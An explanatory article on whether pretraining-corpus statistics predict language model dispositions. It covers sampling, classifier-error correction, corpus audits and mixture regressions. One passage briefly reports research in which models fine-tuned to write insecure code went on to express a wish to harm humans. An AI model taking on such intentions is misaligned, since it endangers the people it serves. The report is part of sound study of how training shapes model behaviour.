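# What aggregate statistics about a pretraining corpus reveal about model dispositions

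## What are corpus statistics and model dispositions?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that for recent models runs to trillions of tokens. Nobody can read that much text, so people describe it with corpus statistics, which are figures that summarise all or a large part of the corpus. Examples include the percentage of the text that is in German and the percentage of documents that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores as toxic.

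A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model says or chooses, such as a political stance, a stereotype or a readiness to deceive. If corpus statistics predicted dispositions, a developer could foresee some of a model's behaviour before training it, and outsiders could learn something about a model without seeing its training text. Whether corpus statistics predict dispositions depends on the statistic, the disposition, and how much of what the model learns from its corpus survives later training.

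### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the result is a base model, which continues documents. Given half a news story, it writes the other half. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters.

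Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text, often code, mathematics and material formatted as instructions and answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually starts with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then uses pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference tuning), and often finishes with tasks that reward success (reinforcement learning).

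These stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI has released all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion of post-training. A statistic computed only on those 8 trillion tokens would leave out more than a quarter of SmolLM3's training text.

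### Dispositions and capabilities

A capability is what a model can do, and a disposition is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026), which calls dispositions "propensities", gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can be able to find the most productive assignment and also tend to hand out responsibilities by gender or age. A test of its scheduling skill would miss this bias if gender and age played no part in the test's tasks.

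Capabilities and dispositions also need different mathematical models. More of a capability is never worse, so the standard model of testing gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function. A system can have too much of a disposition as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that success peaks midway between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, while the best choice, the 50% chance of $30, lies between them.

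*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 28 dispositions, including risk aversion, need for power, conformity and benevolence. Other researchers measure opinions topic by topic. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked a model 550 value-laden questions, collected five answers to each, and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They took the average probabilities of the three stances on a topic as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

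### Four kinds of corpus statistic

A mixture share is the fraction of training tokens that comes from one source, domain or language. Olmo 3's pretraining text is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.89% code and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and the rest is mathematical material. These shares describe the text used in training, which can differ a lot from the text collected. Code made up only about 1.5% of the tokens that Ettinger and colleagues collected for Olmo 3. They roughly tripled the amount of code by repeating it, and raised its share further by cutting web pages.

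Other properties are unlabeled, so a classifier has to label them. Toxicity is the usual example. For Olmo 3, classifiers also sorted the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. Any rate computed from a classifier's labels includes the classifier's mistakes.

Associations measure how often things occur together, such as how often "nurse" appears in the same document as "she", or how often texts on a topic take one side. The stance score is a convenient measure for opinions. It is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. If 300 documents favour nuclear power and 100 oppose it, the score is (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5.

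Concentration measures describe how much of the text comes from a few websites, publishers or authors. The simplest is the share of text from the hundred largest sites. Economists often prefer the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.1 for ten equal sites and about 0.83 when one of ten sites supplies 91% of the text and the others supply 1% each.

### Why the corpus should leave a mark

The training task is the reason to expect a link between corpus statistics and model dispositions. Suppose, using invented counts, that a corpus contains "The nurse said that" 1,000 times, 800 in novels and 200 in hospital newsletters, and that one of three words always follows.

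| Next word | Novels | Newsletters | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| he | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| they | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

At each occurrence, the model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is 1.10 if the model gives the three words equal probabilities, and 0.97 if it overconfidently gives "she" 90% and the others 5% each. The lowest possible average is 0.80, which the model reaches by matching the corpus's own frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%. Training lowers the penalty step by step, so it moves the model's probabilities towards those frequencies.

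That calculation assumes that nothing earlier in the text identifies the source. If something does, the best probability for "she" is 80% in a novel and 30% in a newsletter, whatever their shares of the mixture, although a very small share leaves the model fewer examples to learn from. If newsletters rise to half of the occurrences, the best guess without any clue drops from 70% to 55%, while the best guess inside a newsletter stays at 30%. Training therefore pulls the model towards conditional frequencies, and corpus-wide totals matter most when the context is vague.

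When a base model writes without a prompt, it has no context to narrow its output, so the text reflects the overall composition of its pretraining corpus. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, sampled 5,000 to 10,000 unprompted texts per model and sorted them by domain. When they checked the method against known corpora, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated with the web share of its corpus at r = 0.916. Finer features of style matched less well.

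### How far word statistics go

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest word-level test of the link between corpus statistics and model behavior. It covers 1,418 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training) across three architectures, two corpora and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test used words from tens of thousands of sentences absent from the models' training data. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the probability a model gave each word from three quantities: how frequent the word is, how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how close it is in meaning to its context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance.

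The 98% is the highest of the models' peak fits, which range from 86% to 98% and occur early in training, when bare word frequency dominates the predictions. The fit then drops as models learn longer patterns, and it drops furthest in the largest models, though it still explains at least half of the variance. The fit also barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues took their word counts from the corpus the model had not trained on. Their result is strong evidence that models learn the word statistics of English prose in general, but it shows little about whether two different corpora affect models differently.

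That requires training the same model on different corpora. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did this from scratch, with four corpora and three model sizes. Its measure, unigram cross-entropy, is −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where P(w) is the frequency of word w in the corpus and Q(w) is its frequency in a test. This is the penalty from the nurse example, for an imaginary model that knows only the corpus's word frequencies. A low value means the test's words are common in the corpus. Across ten tests, corpora with lower values produced more accurate models.

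Corpora differ in far more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match between training text and tests within one corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM, a filtered web collection, by how well their words fitted seven chosen tests. They then kept the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% and trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in the match (r = −0.997 over the five selections). Accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. On a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit.

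Changing the word statistics of a corpus changes what the model gets right, but documents with the right words presumably also have the right subject matter, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The scoring method also contributes to the effect, since the model's "answer" in these tests is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as text. The measure failed to rank corpora on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

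### Why values need not follow

Neither study measured a model's values. A corpus contains text by zealots, cynics and civil servants, and a model must handle all of it to predict accurately. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In terms of the nurse example, post-training determines the context. A corpus in which most writing on immigration is hostile could still produce a neutral assistant, if the character it plays is a cautious professional who would stay neutral.

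Bhatia and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3-3B, on two sets of examples. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions, it rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. The pretraining corpus, and therefore every statistic computed from it, was the same for both models. Later preference tuning on standard data changed the stances little. But the experiment did not measure what pretraining contributes, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

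Training can also change a model's values in ways that word counts would not reveal. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models that had learned to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans. Their explanation is that someone who plants vulnerabilities in code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the model's whole character. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to link a corpus to a model's values, and they have three main ways of getting it.

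### Three designs of evidence

The design that takes the fewest resources compares existing models to see whether differences in their corpora correlate with differences in behaviour. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues did this for 92 open base models. Their predictions of test scores improved by 3 to 28% in relative terms when they added details of architecture and corpus to model size and token count. Models trained on a larger share of web data tended to score lower on truthfulness. They chose this design because experiments that alter one ingredient at a time take so much computing and development time.

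This approach has the advantage of covering real models at realistic sizes. But developers do not choose their training data at random. A developer who adds code may also filter web pages more strictly, and a regression can correct only for documented choices. Models from the same family also share most design choices, so 92 models amount to fewer than 92 independent observations. An association found this way still needs to be tested in an experiment.

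In a **comparison across items within one model**, the researcher holds the model and its corpus fixed and compares test items. For example, the researcher might check whether the model completes a fact correctly more often when the corpus mentions the fact's two terms together more often. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) examined this in 32 models and concluded that such co-occurrence does influence their answers. Neither the model's size nor its developer's habits can explain differences between items, because the same trained model answers all of them.

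How well known a fact is can distort the comparison, however. "Paris" and "France" co-occur often, but the fact that connects them also appears in many indirect forms. The 2022 analysis tried to remove such influences statistically, using a causal diagram based on the researchers' own judgement. Comparing items suits the study of stereotypes about professions, because each profession has its own count, but a general readiness to deceive has no similar list of items to compare. The method also cannot show how a different corpus would have changed the model as a whole.

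The third design, **controlled retraining**, trains several models that differ only in one change to the corpus. It is the only one of the three that tests cause directly. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited sections of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and repeated that part of the training. Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced the model's bias, measured as the gap between its accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and its accuracy on sentences that contradict it.

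Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on facts shows why intervention is worth the effort. When they replaced the documents in which a fact's two terms co-occur, accuracy on those facts fell, as the item-level studies would predict, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17 to 44% of the text in that stretch. Co-occurrence is therefore one cause of the learning, but a good part of the learning has other causes.

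Retraining is expensive, so researchers have to compromise on this design. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters over short stretches near the start of pretraining, and an effect there may fade over the trillions of tokens that follow, or in post-training. Their repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different results, so a single pair of models is weak evidence. Removing documents also usually changes word frequencies and subject matter along with the feature under study.

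## How are corpus statistics computed, and how large are their errors?

Some corpus statistics are simple counts. If a corpus records the web address of each document, a program can count the documents from every site exactly. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) did this for C4, an English web corpus of 365 million documents, in under six minutes on one large machine. Measuring what the text contains takes more work. A simple toxicity classifier took more than three hours on the same corpus and cost about $31. A large language model usually labels text more accurately, but at a far higher price. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) puts the cost of classifying 26.5 million Slovak web pages at $12,000 to $90,000, with only the first 400 characters of each page as input.

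Researchers label either a sample, using a method too slow to run on the whole corpus, or the whole corpus, using a faster classifier. Sampling adds random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the classifier's systematic error stays the same however much text it labels.

### Drawing the sample

In a uniform sample, every document has the same chance of selection. Reservoir sampling draws such a sample in a single pass, even when the corpus is too large for a computer's memory and the number of documents is unknown. To draw k documents, the program starts by keeping the first k it reads. It then keeps the i-th document with probability k/i and, if it does, discards one of the k documents it already holds, chosen at random. With k = 1 and a corpus of five documents, the third document enters the sample with probability 1/3, stays when the fourth is read with probability 3/4, and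 stays when the fifth is read with probability 4/5. Its chance of being in the final sample is the product of these, 1/5, which is the same as for the other four documents.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used this method on open pretraining corpora. It first removed code and mathematics and kept only documents that a classifier rated more than 70% likely to be English. Its percentages therefore describe only the English prose in each corpus.

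Random error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 1.4% of 10,000 sampled documents carry some label, the usual 95% interval is 1.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.014 × 0.986 / 10,000), or about 1.2% to 1.6%, whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion.

### Labelling the text

A document's source is the easiest label to obtain, but it may reveal little about the text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that 74.6% of the tokens in Dolma, an open corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a list of sources leaves about three quarters of Dolma undescribed. Website names, by contrast, divide the text too finely. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues counted more than 14 million sites in 200 billion tokens of web text, nearly all with fewer than a thousand pages each.

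Wettig and colleagues instead defined 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They used a small language model to label a million pages and a very large one to label 80,000, then trained classifiers of 140 million parameters to imitate these labels and ran them over all 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). Automatic clustering of similar pages recovered mostly topics (0.46) and largely missed formats (0.13).

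Later projects have applied this kind of labelling more widely. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels every document in a 24-trillion-token corpus by topic, format, complexity and quality. Its classifier has half a billion parameters and agrees with annotators at a rate within 3% of a model 64 times larger. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses Wettig and colleagues' topics to break down the web portion of its Dolma sample. A classifier that imitates a larger model also copies that model's mistakes, so high agreement between the two does not show that the labels are right.

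Similar programs give each document a most probable language and a score, and the developer chooses the minimum score to accept. C4 includes only pages that scored at least 99% for English, compared with the 70% threshold above. A higher threshold removes more text in other languages, and probably more dialect and mixed-language text.

### Documents, tokens and repeats

Once the documents are labeled, a source's share depends on what one counts. Suppose a source supplies 2 of every 100 documents, its documents are on average five times as long as the others, and the developer repeats it three times in training. In the table, one unit of text is the average length of a document from the other sources.

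| What one counts | This source | All others | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Tokens in the corpus | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Tokens seen in training | 30 | 98 | 23% |

The last row is usually the most relevant to what a model learns, because the training penalty is an average over tokens. Developers sometimes repeat sources, as Olmo 3's developers did with code.

The unit of counting also changes the results for real corpora. The largest site in C4 is nytimes.com by page count and patents.google.com by token count. In the Slovak corpus, Šuppa and colleagues found a farm of machine-generated pages that makes up 5.3% of documents but 12.3% of words, because its pages are more than twice as long as average.

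Corpora can rank differently on toxicity depending on whether it is measured per document or per token. Elazar and colleagues searched for terms from a list of potentially toxic expressions. At least one appears in 17.0% of documents in peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, and in 13.8% of documents in OpenWebText, a web corpus. Per 100,000 tokens, though, OpenWebText has about 48 possibly offensive terms and peS2o about 14. Academic papers are longer, with a median of 4,582 tokens against 634, so they have more chances to include at least one such term. Document length also affects classifiers that score single sentences and flag a document if any sentence is rated toxic. If such a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sentences, it wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents with ten sentences and 18% of those with 200.

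Weighting by tokens makes estimates from a sample less precise, because a few very long documents can dominate it. The longest document in The Pile, another open corpus, is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, while the average document has about 1,360. If a uniform sample of 10,000 documents included the encyclopedia, it would make up two thirds of the sample's tokens. A researcher interested in token shares can avoid this by drawing short passages from random positions in the corpus.

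### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of truly toxic documents that it flags, and specificity is the fraction of harmless documents that it leaves unflagged. The flagged documents include the toxic ones it caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

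Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the correction fails when the test flags true cases and non-cases equally often, because its denominator is then zero.

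Suppose a toxicity classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 1.4% of a corpus. The true rate is (0.014 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.004 / 0.79, or about 0.5%. In 100,000 documents, roughly 506 would be toxic. The classifier would catch 405 of them and also flag 995 harmless documents, so 71% of its flags would be wrong. If the specificity is 0.985 instead, the formula gives −0.001 / 0.785, or about −0.1%, which is impossible. At that specificity, the classifier would flag 1.5% of a corpus that contained no toxic text.

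A difference of half a percentage point in specificity can therefore determine whether the estimate makes sense, and few validation sets are large enough to measure specificity that precisely. If a classifier wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless documents, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. With that interval, the true rate in the example could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless documents.

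Studies that use the correction run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set corrected rates to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%, its classifier's false-alarm rate. A zero obtained this way means only that there were too few flags to distinguish from false alarms. The 3.2% came from 3 errors in 94 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing both the data and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times. Most of the methods examined in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods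 for prevalence estimation under misclassification* instead treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

### Measuring rare content

The correction works well for common properties. If a classifier with the same error rates flags 30% of documents as news, changing its specificity by half a percentage point moves the corrected share by less than half a point. But when content is rarer than the classifier's false-alarm rate, most flags are mistakes, and the flagged rate mainly reflects the classifier's errors. Much of the content that matters for safety, such as instructions for weapons or stories about deceptive machines, is presumably this rare.

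Checking flagged documents by hand helps more than labelling a random sample. Elazar and colleagues did this when they searched for personal data in The Stack, a corpus of computer code. Their search pattern for phone numbers matched 505 million strings, but only 9 of the 100 matches they inspected were phone numbers, so they estimated that the corpus contained 45 million. The interval around that estimate is wide because the sample was small, roughly 24 to 82 million, but the raw count was about eleven times too high.

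This procedure removes false alarms but does not add the cases that the search missed. To estimate how many it missed, the researcher needs the search's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it finds, and measuring that requires a collection of true cases. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains only about five if the true rate is 0.5%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic check that caught about a fifth of the faults in customer-service conversations, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a check is almost no evidence of the true rate. Toxicity figures for C4 show a similar problem. Elazar and colleagues' word list flagged 0.01% of its documents as toxic, while their classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's makers had already removed every page that contained a word from a similar list, so a second list was bound to find little.

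Comparing two corpora with one classifier is easier than measuring either of them. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if the error rates are the same in both samples, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the false-alarm term. This leaves the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the measured gap is too small but has the right sign.

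In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), a classifier flagged as toxic 3.12% of sentences in a small corpus that includes transcribed speech to children, and 0.95% in a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia text used to train BERT, an early language model. If we assume for illustration that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, the true rates would be 3.3% and 0.6%. This correction raises the difference only from 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points, but it raises the ratio from about 3 to nearly 6. Claims that one corpus is "three times as toxic" as another are therefore very sensitive to classifier error. Even the difference is reliable only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on speech as on encyclopedia articles, which is doubtful.

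### What audits of open corpora found

Researchers had trained models on C4 for some time before *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provided some of the first detailed documentation of its contents. Dodge and colleagues were surprised to find that patents were the largest source of text. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require filing in a language other than English, and many of these were probably machine-translated. Dodge and colleagues also located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Many sites rent servers abroad, so a server's location is only weak evidence of where an author lives, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

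*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found more basic faults in multilingual corpora. Its 51 volunteers inspected up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentence, and in 87, less than half the text was usable. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. The language identifier did not cover some languages and labeled their text as other languages that looked similar.

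Averages weighted by size understate these faults. In mC4, the share of sentences in the wrong language was 16.0% when every language counted equally but 2.3% when languages were weighted by size, because the largest languages had very few such sentences. The volunteers deliberately examined many of the smallest collections, so 16% is not an estimate for a typical language. Still, if a developer reports that 0.01% of a corpus is Hawaiian, that text may be in another language. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the worst collections with a stronger language identifier, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%, so the filter also removed most of the correct sentences.

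Elazar and colleagues ran the same analyses on ten corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, had at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. In The Pile, 66% did, largely because its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. C4 had no exact copies but did contain clusters of pages generated from one template, such as entries from a phone directory. The share of documents without exact copies can therefore overstate how varied a corpus is.

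*CommonLID* (2026) tested eight popular language identifiers on human-labelled text, including a new collection of web text in 109 languages, and reports that performance is still poor for many languages. For Slovak, Šuppa and colleagues used a language model to write search rules rather than to label documents. The model explored summary tables and read fewer than 200 documents per run, and a program could apply the resulting rules to the whole corpus in under a second. A native speaker then checked samples of the matches.

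The rule for the farm of machine-generated pages matched exactly 1,408,437 documents, but the speaker judged only 14 of 19 sampled pages to be defective, so junk pages on those sites make up somewhere between 2.7% and 4.7% of the corpus. The farm had passed the developers' filters, and it lacked the usual warning signs because its text was in plausible Slovak and had no near-duplicates. A plain random sample was enough to reveal it, since 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages. One of the simple sampling strategies that Šuppa and colleagues tried for comparison also produced more confirmed rules than any run of the exploring model, at less than half the cost.

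### Dialects and mentions of minorities

A classifier can err much more often on some kinds of harmless text than on others, though the calculations so far have assumed equal error rates. C4's word filter, for example, discarded every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. Of 50 removed documents that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian".

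The dialect figures depend on labels from a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets and census data. It labeled just 0.07% of the pages that remained in C4 as African American English. When a label is this rare, a small error rate could fill the category with other informal writing, such as song lyrics, that also contains many listed words. The 42% is therefore less certain than it looks. The finding about sexual orientation does not depend on dialect labels, and for that finding, people read the removed pages.

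Trained classifiers can make the same mistake as word lists. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of abuse. If annotators misread a dialect as hostile, the classifier learns to label it that way. Harmless mentions are so common that even a slight tendency to flag them distorts the totals. Elazar and colleagues counted 146 million harmless mentions of minorities in C4 and 158,000 possibly offensive ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the harmless mentions would produce 146,000 false positives, nearly as many as the possibly offensive mentions.

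When a toxicity classifier's error rates differ between varieties of a language, the correction has to use rates measured separately for each variety instead of a single overall specificity. Suppose the specificity is 0.99 on standard English and 0.95 on a dialect. The classifier would then flag 5% of posts on a forum in that dialect even if none were toxic, and a corpus would appear more toxic simply for including more text in that dialect.

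*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports the distributions of toxicity classifier scores for web text in nine languages. If Polish pages score higher than Dutch ones, they may be more toxic, or the classifiers may give higher scores to equally toxic text in Polish. Only hand-labelled documents in both languages can show which explanation is right.

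## What does the mix of sources predict?

Developers usually describe a pretraining corpus by its shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Researchers can use these shares to predict some test scores and, quite accurately, the loss, which is the average penalty per token that training lowers. They have far less evidence about dispositions. The nearest result concerns truthfulness, and it is weaker than it first looks.

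### A comparison of 92 base models

The 92 base models that Liu and colleagues studied were released between 2019 and 2024 and have 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They took details of the architecture, the number of training tokens, the five mixture shares and the share of English from the developers' documentation. Many developers had documented their mixture only in part, so Liu and colleagues added features of text the models wrote without a prompt, such as the share of web-like text and the frequency of question words.

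They then used decision trees to predict each model's scores on 12 tests. A decision tree sorts models into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether code makes up more than 20% of the corpus, and predicts one score for each group. Their method adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Unlike a straight-line formula, it can represent cases where more of a source helps up to a point and then hurts.

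To check the predictions, they split the models into three groups, fitted the trees on two groups and predicted the third, and repeated this until each group had been predicted. They started with only parameters and token count, then added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the average error most. The table gives that error in percentage points for four of the tests.

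| Test | Guessing the median | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The extra features reduced the error on every test, by 28% on Lambada but only 3% on MathQA, a test of mathematical reasoning. These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues appear to have chosen the features using the same 92 models they used for the final test, and with dozens of candidates, some will help by chance. Repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds rules out one lucky split but does not show that the gains would hold for new models.

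The best-supported link is between the share of code in the corpus and performance on programming and language tests. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code did better at programming and worse on language tests, and a share of 15 to 25% looked like a reasonable compromise. Liu and colleagues checked this by training their own 460-million-parameter models. Raising code from 10% to 20% of the mixture cut the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.533 to 1.350 and raised the loss on Lambada slightly, from 3.406 to 3.419.

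### Truthfulness and web text

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model can fail them because it lacks the facts or because it repeats what people commonly write, so the score mixes capability with disposition. Base models differ little on this test, so guessing the median score is off by only 3.72 points. Using model size and token count to predict the score reduces the error by 0.97 points, and adding all the other features reduces it by a further 0.46.

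Only some of that 0.46 can come from the mixture. The procedure selected five features for TruthfulQA: the share of web-like text in the model's unprompted output, a measure of sentence structure, the documented share of English, the variety of word pairs in the output and a detail of the architecture. It did not select the documented share of web text. The often-quoted link between web data and lower truthfulness is therefore between two behaviours of the model. Anyone with access to the model can measure how web-like its output is, but only after training.

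The output might still be a good stand-in for the corpus, since the web's share of one correlated at 0.92 with its share of the other. The correlation was lower for other sources, at 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. But the models were trained on only three corpora, so each correlation depends on about three distinct mixtures, however many models it includes.

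Liu and colleagues also tested the web result directly, with three 460-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens each. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.9% with 30% web text, 28.4% with 50% and 28.0% with 90%. The scores fall in the expected order, but the whole drop is about seven questions. The model with 50% web text did best on a finer measure, which compares the probabilities of the best true and best false answers. Differences this small, with one run per mixture, give the hypothesis very little support.

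### Shares that must sum to one

Raising one share always lowers another. Take a corpus of 60% web text, 20% code, 10% books and 10% academic writing. If a developer raises web text to 80% and shrinks the rest in proportion, code falls to 10%, and books and academic writing fall to 5% each. Suppose that truthfulness depends only on the share of books and rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point. Truthfulness would then fall by one point. In a regression on the web share alone, each added percentage point of web text would appear to lower truthfulness by 0.05 points, although web text had no effect. The results from the three retrained models are ambiguous in the same way, because Liu and colleagues kept the other sources in fixed proportion to one another.

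Because the shares must sum to 100%, they are also correlated with one another. If five shares have equal variance, their average pairwise correlation is −1/4, or −1/(K − 1) for K sources. A linear regression cannot estimate separate effects for all five, since each share is 100% minus the other four. The usual remedy is to leave one source out. The coefficient for web text then describes replacing the omitted source with web text, so it depends on which source is omitted.

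To make these comparisons explicit, the regression replaces the shares with log-ratios, the logarithms of ratios between shares. In the example, ln(web/books) rises from ln 6, or 1.79, to ln 16, or 2.77, while ln(code/books) stays at 0.69 because code and books shrank by the same proportion. Four such log-ratios fully describe a mixture of five sources, and unlike the shares, they can vary freely.

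However, log-ratios are undefined when a corpus contains none of a source, as is true of many corpora. Researchers have to replace the zero with a small value, and choosing 0.01% instead of 0.1% changes the log-ratio by 2.3, more than twice the change in the example. Log-ratios also can't separate the effects of sources that developers always change together.

Decision trees still work when features overlap, but the choice among overlapping features can be nearly arbitrary. The documented web share may therefore matter for TruthfulQA even though the procedure did not select it.

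### Related models, developers and dates

The 92 models include 17 from the Pythia family, 11 from CodeGen and 9 from Qwen. All the Pythia models were trained on The Pile, eight of them on a deduplicated version, so the 17 models represent at most two distinct mixtures. In survey statistics, n observations in groups of m carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 92 models formed 23 families of four with a correlation of 0.8, they would carry about as much information as 27 independent models.

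Model families also make cross-validation too easy. If the fitting set includes Pythia 6.9B and the test set includes Pythia 12B, the trees can use the data mixture to identify the family and predict a score close to the 6.9B model's. Keeping each family in a single fold would make the test harder and more informative.

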